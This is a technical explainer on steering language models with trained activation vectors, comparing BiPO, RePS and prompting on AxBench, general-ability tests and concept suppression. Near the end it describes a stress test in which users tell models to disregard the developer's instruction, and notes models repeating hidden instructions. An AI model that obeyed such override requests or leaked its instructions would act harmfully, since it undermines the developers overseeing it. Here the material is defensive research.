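This can work because of attention, which lets each token use information from earlier ones. While a transformer processes the prompt, each layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, for later tokens to use. Changing the residual stream at a prompt token also changes the keys and values that later layers compute there. The concept can then influence every word of the answer through attention, although nothing has been added to the residual stream at that word. An edit to the last prompt token also affects the first word of the answer directly, because the model predicts that word from it.

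*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares choices of tokens on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The prompts average 13 to 21 tokens. Each cell below gives the best overall score, then the best concept rating, which may come from a run with different settings.

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including the answer | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
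| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

Editing the whole prompt brought out the concept most strongly, even more than editing every token of the prompt and answer. But it gave poor overall scores, perhaps because it changes the tokens that contain the user's request. The first few tokens mostly mark the chat format, and later tokens attend little to most of them, so editing them does little harm but has little effect. The last few tokens come just before the answer and affect it strongly. Splitting four edits between the start and end of the prompt worked best on all three models, although on the 2B model it beat editing the last four tokens by only 0.01, with ten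 concepts.

Wu and colleagues found little benefit in restricting steering to certain steps of the answer, but the direction of the prompt-only vector is trained under its restriction. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, vectors trained to steer every token have different best directions and can't simply be converted into prompt-only ones.

### Steering scores

The full test used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. It covered only one layer per model and left out the later Gemma layers where steering had done worst. The table also includes vectors trained with preference objectives, which make an answer with the concept more probable than one without it. For factor sampling, the preference objective is RePS, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper.

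| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Qwen, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| *Language-modelling objective* | | | |
| Every token, sampled factors | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Every token, learned factor | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only, learned factor | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| *Preference objective* | | | |
| Every token, sampled factors | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
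| Every token, learned factor | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only, learned factor | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

With the language-modelling objective, learning the factor raised all three scores, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. This is a good result because the method gets only one factor per concept, while the sampled-factor vectors used the best of 14 factors. With a preference objective, the gains were smaller, and the score dropped slightly on the 9B model. Restricting the edit to the prompt improved scores in all six comparisons, with the largest gains on Qwen.

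The best prompt-only vectors beat prompting clearly on the 2B model but by only 0.042 on Qwen. The Qwen result comes from 100 concepts with one training run each, so the lead could easily change if the experiment were repeated. On the 9B model, prompting scored 0.17 points higher than the vectors.

### Effects on general ability

AxBench's requests are short and mostly undemanding, so a vector can score well on them while damaging abilities the benchmark doesn't test. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* therefore measured steered models on small versions of two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The results below are averages over 50 concepts, for vectors with learned factors and the language-modelling objective. The last three rows give the AxBench overall score for the GSM8K answers.

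| Test and model | No steering | Prompting | Every token | Prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2B | 54.0% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| MMLU, 9B | 74.0% | 62.1% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 74.0% | 63.8% | 41.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K, 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K, 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |
| Steering score, 2B | – | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
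| Steering score, 9B | – | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Steering score, Qwen | – | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

Steering at every token left the models almost unable to solve the word problems. The 9B model's accuracy fell from 93% to under 9%, with a vector that had scored 0.821 on AxBench. One wrong digit in any step of a solution spoils the result, and steering at every token affects the model as it writes each digit. Prompt-only steering preserved most of the ability, but it still lowered accuracy by about 25 to 29 percentage points for the Gemma models and about 19 for Qwen.

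On the Gemma models, part of this advantage comes from weaker steering. The word problems came in prompts of about 1,000 tokens, where editing four tokens had much less influence than in AxBench's short prompts. On Gemma, the prompt-only vectors got lower steering scores than vectors applied at every token, so a fair comparison would first have to match their strength. On Qwen, the prompt-only vectors did better at both steering and arithmetic, which is much stronger evidence for editing only the prompt. Even there, an ordinary written instruction steered better and kept more of the model's accuracy.

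In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, reducing the factors of the every-token vectors to 80% and 50% of their learned values preserved more accuracy, but made it easier for requests that explicitly asked the model to avoid the concept to cancel the steering. Vectors at full strength resisted these requests best, and prompting resisted them least. The prompt-only vectors offered a better balance between resistance and accuracy than the every-token vectors did at any of the three strengths.

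## Preference objectives, from BiPO to RePS

The language-modelling objective trains a steering vector on one answer per instruction, which contains the concept. A preference objective uses two answers to each instruction, one with the concept and one without, and trains the vector to make the first more probable relative to the second.

AxBench's data contain no such pairs, because the examples with the concept and those without it answer different instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore generated an ordinary answer to each of the 72 instructions whose answers include the concept. For example, one instruction asks what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The answer with the concept compares fixed assets to proteins and enzymes that keep an organisation's metabolism going. The ordinary answer is a textbook definition that mentions property, machinery and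 depreciation.

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences between answers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that AxBench's steering methods did badly because their training ignored this kind of signal. The analogy is loose, because the "winning" answer in each pair is just the one with the concept. No person judged these pairs, and many readers would prefer the textbook definition.

### DPO and BiPO

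Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used way to train a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. As Meng, Xia and Chen explain in *SimPO* (2024), DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. An answer therefore scores well if training has made it more probable, even if it's still improbable.

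Cao and colleagues adapted DPO to steering vectors in 2024 under the name BiPO, for bi-directional preference optimisation. Call the answer with the concept yᶜ and the ordinary answer yᵒ. Let p be the original model's probabilities and p′ the probabilities when d·v is added to the activations, where d is either 1 or −1. In the version that Wu and colleagues restate, BiPO computes

Δ = log [p′(yᶜ | x) / p(yᶜ | x)] − log [p′(yᵒ | x) / p(yᵒ | x)]

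loss = −log σ(d · β · Δ)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is fixed at 0.1. Each training step sets d to 1 or −1 at random. If d is 1, the model runs with v added, and the loss falls as the answer with the concept becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. If d is −1, the model runs with v subtracted and the sign inside σ flips, so the loss falls as the ordinary answer becomes relatively more likely. This trains a single vector to promote the concept when added and suppress it when subtracted.

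### What the reference model does to the loss

An example pair of answers, with invented numbers, shows how the reference model can limit steering. The instruction asks how to mend a bicycle tyre, and the concept is weddings. The table gives each answer's total log-probability, with the average per token in brackets. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

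| Answer | Tokens | Original model | With the vector added | With the vector's component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | −12 (−0.6) | −30 (−1.5) | −12 (−0.6) |
| With weddings | 24 | −72 (−3.0) | −48 (−2.0) | −84 (−3.5) |

For the vector added with d = 1, BiPO gives

Δ = (−48 + 72) − (−30 + 12) = 42

loss = −log σ(4.2) = 0.015

Before training, Δ was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The slope of the loss has dropped to about 3% of its initial value, so this pair now has little influence on the vector. Yet the steered model still makes the ordinary answer e¹⁸ (about 66 million) times as probable as the wedding answer, so if it generated its own answer, it would probably not mention weddings.

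Rearranging the formula shows why:

Δ = [log p′(yᶜ | x) − log p′(yᵒ | x)] + [log p(yᵒ | x) − log p(yᶜ | x)]

The second bracket depends only on the original model, so it never changes. Here it equals −12 + 72 = 60, which cancels the original model's tendency towards the ordinary answer. BiPO therefore measures how far the vector has moved the odds, and its loss can be close to zero long before the odds favour the concept.

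Wu and colleagues object to BiPO's reference model because steering often aims at behaviour that is very improbable under the original model, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Keeping the steered model close to the original then works against that aim. They expected BiPO to fail most clearly when the change in behaviour is drastic.

The formula has another weakness, which doesn't depend on staying close to the original. A vector can lower the loss by making ordinary answers less likely, without making the desired one any likelier. Suppose a vector lowered the ordinary answer's log-probability to −70 and the wedding answer's to −80. Then Δ would be 50 and the loss even lower, at 0.007, although the wedding answer would be less probable than it was without steering.

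### The RePS loss

RePS (reference-free preference steering; Wu et al., NeurIPS 2025) drops the log ratios. It builds on SimPO (Meng et al.), a simplified preference objective that scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, because the total log-probability falls with every extra token.

The positive half of RePS runs the model with αv added, where α is a randomly sampled steering factor. Writing p⁺ for the resulting probabilities and |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, it computes

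Δ⁺ = β⁺ · log p⁺(yᶜ | x) / |yᶜ| − log p⁺(yᵒ | x) / |yᵒ|

β⁺ = max(log p(yᵒ | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1)

The first term of Δ⁺ is the average log-probability of the answer with the concept, multiplied by β⁺, and the second is the average for the ordinary answer. The weight β⁺ is 1 when the original model assigns the answer with the concept at least as high a probability as the ordinary one, and it grows as the answer with the concept becomes less probable. Calling RePS "reference-free" is therefore slightly misleading, because it still needs the original model's probabilities. In the example, β⁺ is 60, the same number as in BiPO's second bracket. BiPO adds it to Δ, which makes the task easier, while RePS uses it to put more weight on the answer with the concept.

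For the tyre example,

Δ⁺ = 60 × (−2.0) − (−1.5) = −118.5

loss = −log σ(−118.5) ≈ 118.5

When z is this far below zero, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z. The loss is then about 60 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 118.5, where 2.0 and 1.5 are how far the average log-probabilities of the wedding answer and the ordinary answer fall below zero. Raising the wedding answer's average by 0.1 lowers the loss by 6, while lowering the ordinary answer's by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.1. The positive half of RePS is therefore very close to the language-modelling objective, with a small extra push against the ordinary answer. The training pressure also lasts much longer than BiPO's. If the ordinary answer stayed at −1.5, Δ⁺ would reach zero only when the wedding answer's average rose to −0.025, a typical token probability of about 97.5%.

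These results assume that β⁺ uses total log-probabilities, as Wu and colleagues and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* both print the formula. With averages, β⁺ would be 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, Δ⁺ would be −3.3 and the loss would be 3.3. The ordinary answer would then have about 40% as much influence as the wedding answer, instead of less than 2%. The version used in the training code therefore determines whether RePS learns from the contrast between two answers or mostly from one of them.

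The negative half removes the vector's component from each activation instead of adding anything:

h′ = h − [ReLU(h · v) / ‖v‖²] v

If v is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on v and becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. An activation of (1, −2) has a negative projection and stays as it is. With the component removed, the ordinary answer becomes the winner. Writing p⁻ for the new probabilities,

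Δ⁻ = β⁻ · log p⁻(yᵒ | x) / |yᵒ| − log p⁻(yᶜ | x) / |yᶜ|

β⁻ = max(log p(yᶜ | x) − log p(yᵒ | x), 1)

The original model nearly always favours the ordinary answer, so β⁻ is usually 1. In the example, Δ⁻ = −0.6 + 3.5 = 2.9, which gives a loss of 0.05. RePS adds the losses of the two halves. In the second half, it uses negative steering factors for LoRA and LoReFT, because they have no single direction to remove.

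With these numbers, the negative half contributes 0.05 to a total loss of about 118.6, so it can barely influence the vector. But Wu and colleagues tried training without it and rejected that version because of its scores on their development concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* dropped the negative half when training vectors with learned factors, and these still did better than vectors trained with the language-modelling objective, so the gains don't require the negative half, though it may help.

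### Scores for a single vector

The table compares single vectors trained with the three objectives. The language-modelling and RePS vectors both use sampled factors. Wu and colleagues left BiPO out for the Gemma-3 models because it had done so badly on smaller models.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS | RePS minus language modelling | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.698 |
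| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.038 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.104 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.044 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.011 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.041 | 1.547 |

According to the leaderboard that Stanford NLP maintains, RePS averages 0.720 on the Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.650 for the language-modelling objective. Most of the improvement over ReFT-r1's 0.543 came from better training of the plain vector, which added 0.107. The new objective added the remaining 0.070.

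RePS beats prompting in one setting, layer 10 of the 2B model. Its gain over language modelling is about 0.1 at the earlier layer of each Gemma-2 model and less than half that at the later layer, so it doesn't solve the problem of steering at later layers. BiPO averages 0.192, below even DiffMean's 0.239.

The higher Gemma-3 scores come from a different test, so an improvement from 0.892 to 1.230 doesn't mean that steering works better on larger models. Wu and colleagues let the Gemma-3 models write up to 768 tokens per answer instead of 128, after finding that prompting did best at that length, and used 100 concepts instead of 500. They also changed the training data. AxBench's concepts come from ordinary text, code and mathematics. For a mathematical concept, the benchmark takes its training instructions from mathematics datasets but its test instructions from AlpacaEval, so a vector is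 trained on one kind of request and tested on another. For Gemma-3, all the training instructions came from the pool for ordinary text.

RePS's lead almost disappears on Gemma-3. Wu and colleagues suggest that their larger search for training settings on these models helped every objective. The leads may also be partly due to chance. Each score averages about 500 answers, from five scored instructions for each of 100 concepts. If individual answers vary by about 0.7 points, that variation alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.03. A lead of 0.011 would then be no evidence of a real difference, and a lead of 0.041 would be weak evidence.

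### Scores for LoRA and LoReFT

RePS can train any edit whose strength can vary, so Wu and colleagues also applied it to rank-4 LoRA and LoReFT at four layers of each model.

| Test | LoRA, language modelling | LoRA, RePS | LoReFT, language modelling | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 concepts | 0.710 | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 concepts | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
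| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 concepts | 0.578 | 0.631 | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 concepts | 0.549 | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.714 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.129 | 0.436 |

RePS improved LoRA in all six tests, by 0.05 to 0.09 points on Gemma-2 and by less than 0.01 on Gemma-3. On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT both beat prompting on both lists of concepts when trained with RePS. However, RePS made LoReFT slightly worse in one of the 2B tests and clearly worse on Gemma-3-12B, so the improvement is less consistent than the paper claims.

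LoReFT's scores fall sharply on the largest model, to 0.129 with language modelling and 0.436 with RePS, while a single vector scores 1.228 and 1.269 respectively. The extra flexibility that helped LoReFT so much in the original AxBench results seems to have become a handicap. The training settings may be to blame, because Wu and colleagues note in an appendix that finding reasonable ones for LoReFT on this model would have taken an impractical number of runs. The 0.436 is therefore weak evidence of the best LoReFT could do, and RePS's large lead over language modelling here may just mean that it is less sensitive to poor settings.

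*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* suggests overfitting as another cause. On Gemma-2-2B, even rank-1 LoReFT could fit its 72 training examples so closely that it steered the model on the training instructions but failed on new ones. A plain vector adds the same amount to every activation, so it can't memorise instructions in this way. If bringing out one concept takes only one direction, the other three dimensions of a rank-4 edit may mostly learn patterns specific to the training set.

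### BiPO's fixed steering factor

The comparison with BiPO may be unfair because the language-modelling and RePS vectors were trained with sampled factors, while BiPO was trained with a factor of 1 throughout. Among plain vectors trained at a factor of 1, BiPO's preference objective scored higher (0.192) than AxBench's unsuccessful supervised vector (0.026), although the two results come from different papers and only BiPO's settings were chosen for steering.

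The fixed factor may have hurt the BiPO vector, but it can't explain why BiPO failed with LoRA and LoReFT. These methods sampled factors from 0.2 to 2 in training, with an average of 1.1, so BiPO's fixed factor of 1 was close to normal strength. BiPO still averaged only 0.176 for LoRA and 0.076 for LoReFT on Gemma-2, compared with 0.640 and 0.751 for language modelling. AxBench's first versions of LoRA and LoReFT had also done well without factor sampling.

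Training in two directions is also an unlikely cause, because RePS uses negative factors for LoRA and LoReFT too and still gets high scores. The remaining possible causes are the reference model, the use of totals instead of averages, and the missing weight on the answer with the concept. No experiment changes these one at a time, so the result supports the objection to the reference model but doesn't separate its effect from the other two.

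Some evidence against BiPO comes from outside AxBench. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues on steering Google's Gemini with BiPO vectors, which found the method less effective on a model of that size. BiPO was originally used for goals such as truthful answers, where a modest shift from ordinary behaviour may be enough. AxBench requires a much stranger change, because its concepts are usually unrelated to the request.

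### RePS against language modelling

Both objectives had the same training instructions, sampled factors and search budget, so this comparison is much closer to fair. The development concepts may still have biased it. Wu and colleagues drew ten concepts at random from the list for layer 20 of the 9B model and trained a RePS vector for each. They kept the three whose scores across factors correlated most closely with the average, and used them to choose the settings for every objective. This procedure selects concepts that are typical of how RePS vectors respond to changes in the factor, though it doesn't favour concepts on which RePS scores highly. Language-modelling vectors may respond differently, in which case these concepts would be a worse guide to their best settings.

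A development set of three concepts also makes the choice noisy. When Wu and colleagues repeated identical runs with different random seeds, the best score varied by up to 0.05, about as much as some of RePS's leads.

The chosen settings differ mainly in training length. The number of steps in the table equals the 72 examples divided by the batch size, times the number of passes through the data.

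| Model | Language modelling, steps | RePS, steps | RePS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36 | 216 | 0.093 and 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 216 | 0.104 and 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 108 | 72 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 | 216 | 0.041 |

RePS has its smallest lead over language modelling on the only model where it trained for fewer steps. The search could have picked 216 steps for language modelling too, so RePS wasn't allowed more training. Longer training may help RePS and harm language modelling, for example because RePS is slower to overfit. But the search chose between short and long training based on three concepts, and comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps would show how much of the lead comes from the loss itself. On three of the four models, the search for RePS chose the longest training and smallest batch available, so even longer training might raise its scores further.

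Some features of the benchmark could affect the results for both objectives. Wu and colleagues found that leaving the end-of-answer marker out of training raised the steering scores, and suspected that the language model judge was biased toward longer answers. They also used another language model to analyze the vectors' failures and write new training examples to correct them, but this took much more computation and hardly improved the scores.

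### Similar directions, different failures

For the same concept, RePS and the language-modelling objective produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, as shown by their high cosine similarity. The two kinds of vector also gave similar results when Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output weights to see which tokens it makes more or less probable. This similarity is to be expected if the positive half of RePS is mostly a weighted language-modelling loss.

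Two vectors with a high cosine similarity can still produce different behaviour. At a similarity of 0.9, they are 26 degrees apart, and each has a component perpendicular to the other that is 44% as long as the full vector. Multiplying by a large steering factor enlarges that component along with the rest.

The difference between RePS and language-modelling vectors is visible when steering is too strong. Wu and colleagues asked a model which herbs can be dried while steering it towards enjoyable experiences with a factor of 40. Neither vector produced a useful answer. The RePS vector produced sentence fragments, such as "a joyous gathering that brings delight", while the language-modelling vector produced mostly loose words and commas, with "delightful" and "joyful" repeated. The researchers report the same pattern for all concepts and conclude that RePS vectors capture something about whole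 sequences, while the others work more at the level of single words.

The evidence doesn't fully support this interpretation. The judge's fluency ratings followed similar trends for both kinds of vector, so the benchmark's measure doesn't reflect the difference readers can see at extreme strengths. Differences in training length could also produce different failures. A test with vectors matched for training steps and length would separate these explanations.

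On the Gemma-2 models, Wu and colleagues found that language-modelling vectors detect concepts better than RePS vectors, with a higher average AUROC. Because RePS vectors steer better, this is further evidence that a vector need not be a good detector to steer well. A developer who wants one vector for both steering and detection may prefer the language-modelling objective or ReFT-r1.

### Later objectives

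The table uses the scores given earlier from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* for a second comparison of the two kinds of training. It shows how many points a preference objective added to the language-modelling score. The first row uses RePS with both halves and sampled factors, while the other rows use only the positive half, with learned factors.

| Vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
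|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, sampled factors | 0.093 | 0.104 | 0.149 |
| Every token, learned factor | 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Prompt-only, learned factor | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.053 |

The preference objective helped in every case, including on a model from a different family, so RePS's lead on Gemma-2 is unlikely to have been an accident of one search. However, the gain was only about a third to two thirds as large when training also set the factor. Preference training and a learned factor may partly fix the same problem, perhaps a mismatch between the steering strength in training and in use. The missing negative half could also explain some of the drop.

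Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B*, a leaderboard page from May 2026, lists a second score of 0.877, apparently from a rerun, for the RePS-type vector at layer 20 of the 9B model, beside the published 0.892. The learned-factor vector scored 0.886 there, between the two, and differences this small shouldn't count for much. The page also lists an "oracle" score of 1.022 for the rerun, presumably from choosing the best factor with hindsight. If so, a better choice of strength could add more points than the change from language modelling to preferences did.

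The stronger steering has a drawback when the vector acts on every token. In each cell below, the first number is for the language-modelling objective and the second is for the preference objective, both with learned factors. MMLU and GSM8K are the multiple-choice and arithmetic tests described earlier. The steering score is measured on the GSM8K answers.

| Vector and test | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
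|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, MMLU | 41.5% / 37.8% | 54.2% / 41.3% | 41.1% / 39.2% |
| Every token, GSM8K | 10.7% / 5.6% | 8.6% / 4.2% | 6.6% / 6.9% |
| Every token, steering score | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Prompt-only, MMLU | 52.9% / 51.3% | 55.4% / 56.2% | 58.4% / 59.2% |
| Prompt-only, GSM8K | 50.5% / 50.3% | 68.4% / 66.8% | 78.2% / 79.2% |
| Prompt-only, steering score | 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 1.04 / 1.08 |

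When every token was steered, the preference objective raised steering scores but in most cases lowered accuracy further, for example by 13 percentage points on MMLU for the 9B model. With prompt-only vectors, it improved steering on all three models and changed accuracy by less than two points. The preference objective therefore seems most useful when the edit is restricted.

In the July blog post *On representation steering*, RePS's first author, Wu (2025), described the new methods since AxBench as promising but not breakthroughs and noted that they still trailed prompting.

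*Steer Like the LLM*, the method that beat prompting on two of AxBench's four datasets, trains its models to imitate the changes that a steering prompt makes to the activations, rather than training them on example answers. These changes are strong at some tokens and very weak at others, so the method estimates a separate strength for each token from its activation. Wu and colleagues had gained almost nothing from token-by-token strengths when they trained on example answers. This suggests that the imitation target matters, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

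## Suppressing a concept instead of adding it

Developers often want a model to leave something out, such as legal advice, a competitor's name or emojis. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could suppress a concept by subtracting a vector trained to add it. They used the plain vectors they had already trained with the language-modelling and RePS objectives. When users only asked for the unwanted concept, a written instruction to avoid it worked better than the vectors. When users also tried to override that instruction, the vectors worked much better than the instruction on the larger models.

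### Negative steering factors

Suppression uses the same formula as steering, h′ = h + αv, but with a negative α. Wu and colleagues reversed the signs of their test factors, which gave −2 to −50 for Gemma-2 and −20 to −400 for Gemma-3. The vectors needed no further training.

Steering with a negative factor differs slightly from the operation that the negative half of the RePS loss trains. A negative factor subtracts the same amount of v from every token's activation, while RePS training removes each activation's own component along v. The table compares the two for v = (0.6, 0.8) and a factor of −5.

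| Activation | Projection on v | After removal | New projection | After subtraction | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | 0 | (1, −7) | −5 |

Removal stops at zero, so it doesn't change the second token, which contains nothing of the concept. Subtraction pushes both tokens past zero into negative values, where the effect is harder to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one side effect in a model whose output layer reads concept directions directly. Plain subtraction makes the concept's tokens less likely, but it also makes unrelated tokens that happen to point the opposite way more likely, and these can dominate the text. A ReLU gate avoids this problem by subtracting only the positive contributions.

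*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tested both subtraction and projection removal while changing the tense and aspect of verbs. Subtracting the whole vector for the original tense often made steering worse, by an average of 4% on Llama-8B and 12.5% on Qwen-7B. Removing only the projection avoided most of this loss. Wu and colleagues report suppression scores only for subtraction, so their vectors might do better with projection removal.

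Changing a vector's sign to suppress a concept also assumes that adding the vector promotes it. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), some directions that are more active on texts with a concept suppress that concept when added. This risk mainly applies to directions found through detection, because training a vector to bring out the concept normally ensures that adding it has that effect.

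### Scoring the absence of a concept

A model asked an ordinary question about a bicycle tyre would not mention weddings anyway, so a method that did nothing to suppress that concept would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite the test instructions to ask for the concept. For example, the user might ask how to mend a tyre, with references to weddings. The prompting baseline is an instruction to avoid the concept, also written by a language model and placed before the user's request. It serves as a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a chat model.

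The judge rates the concept from 0 to 2 as before, and the score then turns this rating round:

absence rating = 2 − concept rating

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the absence, instruction and fluency ratings. A fluent, relevant answer scores 2 if it never mentions weddings, 1.5 if it mentions them in passing (a concept rating of 1) and 0 if it is full of them. Suppression scores are not comparable with steering scores, because a good answer here has to ignore part of the user's request, which makes the instruction rating harder to interpret than in the steering test.

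### When the user asks for the concept

Prompting did best in all six settings.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Language modelling | RePS | RePS minus language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 | −0.006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 | −0.054 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 | −0.028 |
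| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 | 0.123 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 | 0.091 |

RePS scores 0.347 points lower than prompting at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.227 points lower on the 27B model. The choice of layer also affects suppression. On both Gemma-2 models, the RePS vector scores about 0.27 points lower at the later layer than at the earlier one.

RePS is slightly behind language modelling on Gemma-2 and clearly ahead on Gemma-3. The Gemma-2 result is surprising because only RePS trains for suppression. On the Gemma-2 models, a vector trained only to add a concept apparently works just as well when subtracted. RePS may have lost its advantage because it removes the concept in training but subtracts the vector in use, but then it's unclear why the advantage appears on Gemma-3. RePS's leads there are larger than its leads in the steering test (0.011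 and 0.041).

### When the user tries to override the instruction

For a harder test, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as writing only in Spanish, using only capital letters, adding emojis or hashtags, or giving several telephone numbers. For each rule, they trained a vector to make the model follow it, then applied the vector with a negative factor to stop the model from following it. A small program for each rule checked whether the answers followed it, and a language model rated only instruction-following and fluency.

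In the ordinary version, the user asks the model to follow the rule and the developer wants the opposite. In the override version, the user also tells the model to disregard the developer's instruction. Wu and colleagues placed the developer's instruction either before or after the user's message. They chose the vectors' factors using the ordinary version, so the factors weren't tuned for the override version.

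| Method | 12B, ordinary | 12B, override | 27B, ordinary | 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Language-modelling vector | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the RePS vector kept 76% of its ordinary score. Prompting kept 36% with the instruction before the user's message and 17% with it after. The test used only 20 rules, so RePS's lead of 0.034 over the language-modelling vector could be chance, but its lead of 0.459 over the better prompt is too large to be.

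The vectors already beat prompting on these two models in the ordinary version, although prompting had won the earlier test with AxBench concepts. Written instructions may be worse at preventing a style of writing than at excluding a topic. In the override results, prompting therefore starts lower on these rules and also loses more of its score.

### Skill at following instructions

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger models' skill at following instructions. Prompting relies on this skill, but the same skill makes a model better at obeying a user who tells it to ignore the prompt, since both instructions reach it as text. Steering adds αv to the activations whatever the user writes, so there is no instruction for the user to cancel. The user's message can still push the activations towards the unwanted behaviour, which would explain why the vectors lost about a quarter of their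 score.

*IHDec* (2026), which studies conflicts between instructions of different priority, gives the same explanation. Among the Qwen3 models it tested, larger models did not do substantially better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse.

However, the Gemma models in these tests may be unusually bad at giving a developer's instruction priority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Gemma-3-27B obeyed a demand only 2 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when both demands were in the user's message. This model's chat format has no separate place for a system prompt and joins it to the user's message. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that Gemma-2 doesn't support system prompts either.

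On the newer Gemma-4 models, the effect grew with size, from −0.03 on the smallest to 0.19 on the next and 0.45 on the 31B model. Larger size can evidently give a prompt more influence if the model has learned to treat the system prompt differently. Having a system prompt isn't enough by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B followed it in only 10% of conflicts. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also found no steady trend with size when users pressed models to contradict the evidence. The two Gemma-3 results are real, but they don't establish that prompting generally becomes weaker on larger models.

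### Long contexts

Wu and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-12B with long inputs whose contents worked against the developer's instruction. The RePS vector did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. They applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the input and to the answer.

The best place for a written instruction thus depends on how the user resists it. Placing it last worked well with long inputs, perhaps because it came right before the answer, but gave the worst scores in the override test. The models also often repeated an instruction placed last at the start of their answers, which revealed it to the user. Developers who want to keep their instructions private have a reason to prefer the vector even where the scores are equal, since a vector has no wording to repeat.

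### Users who resist an added concept

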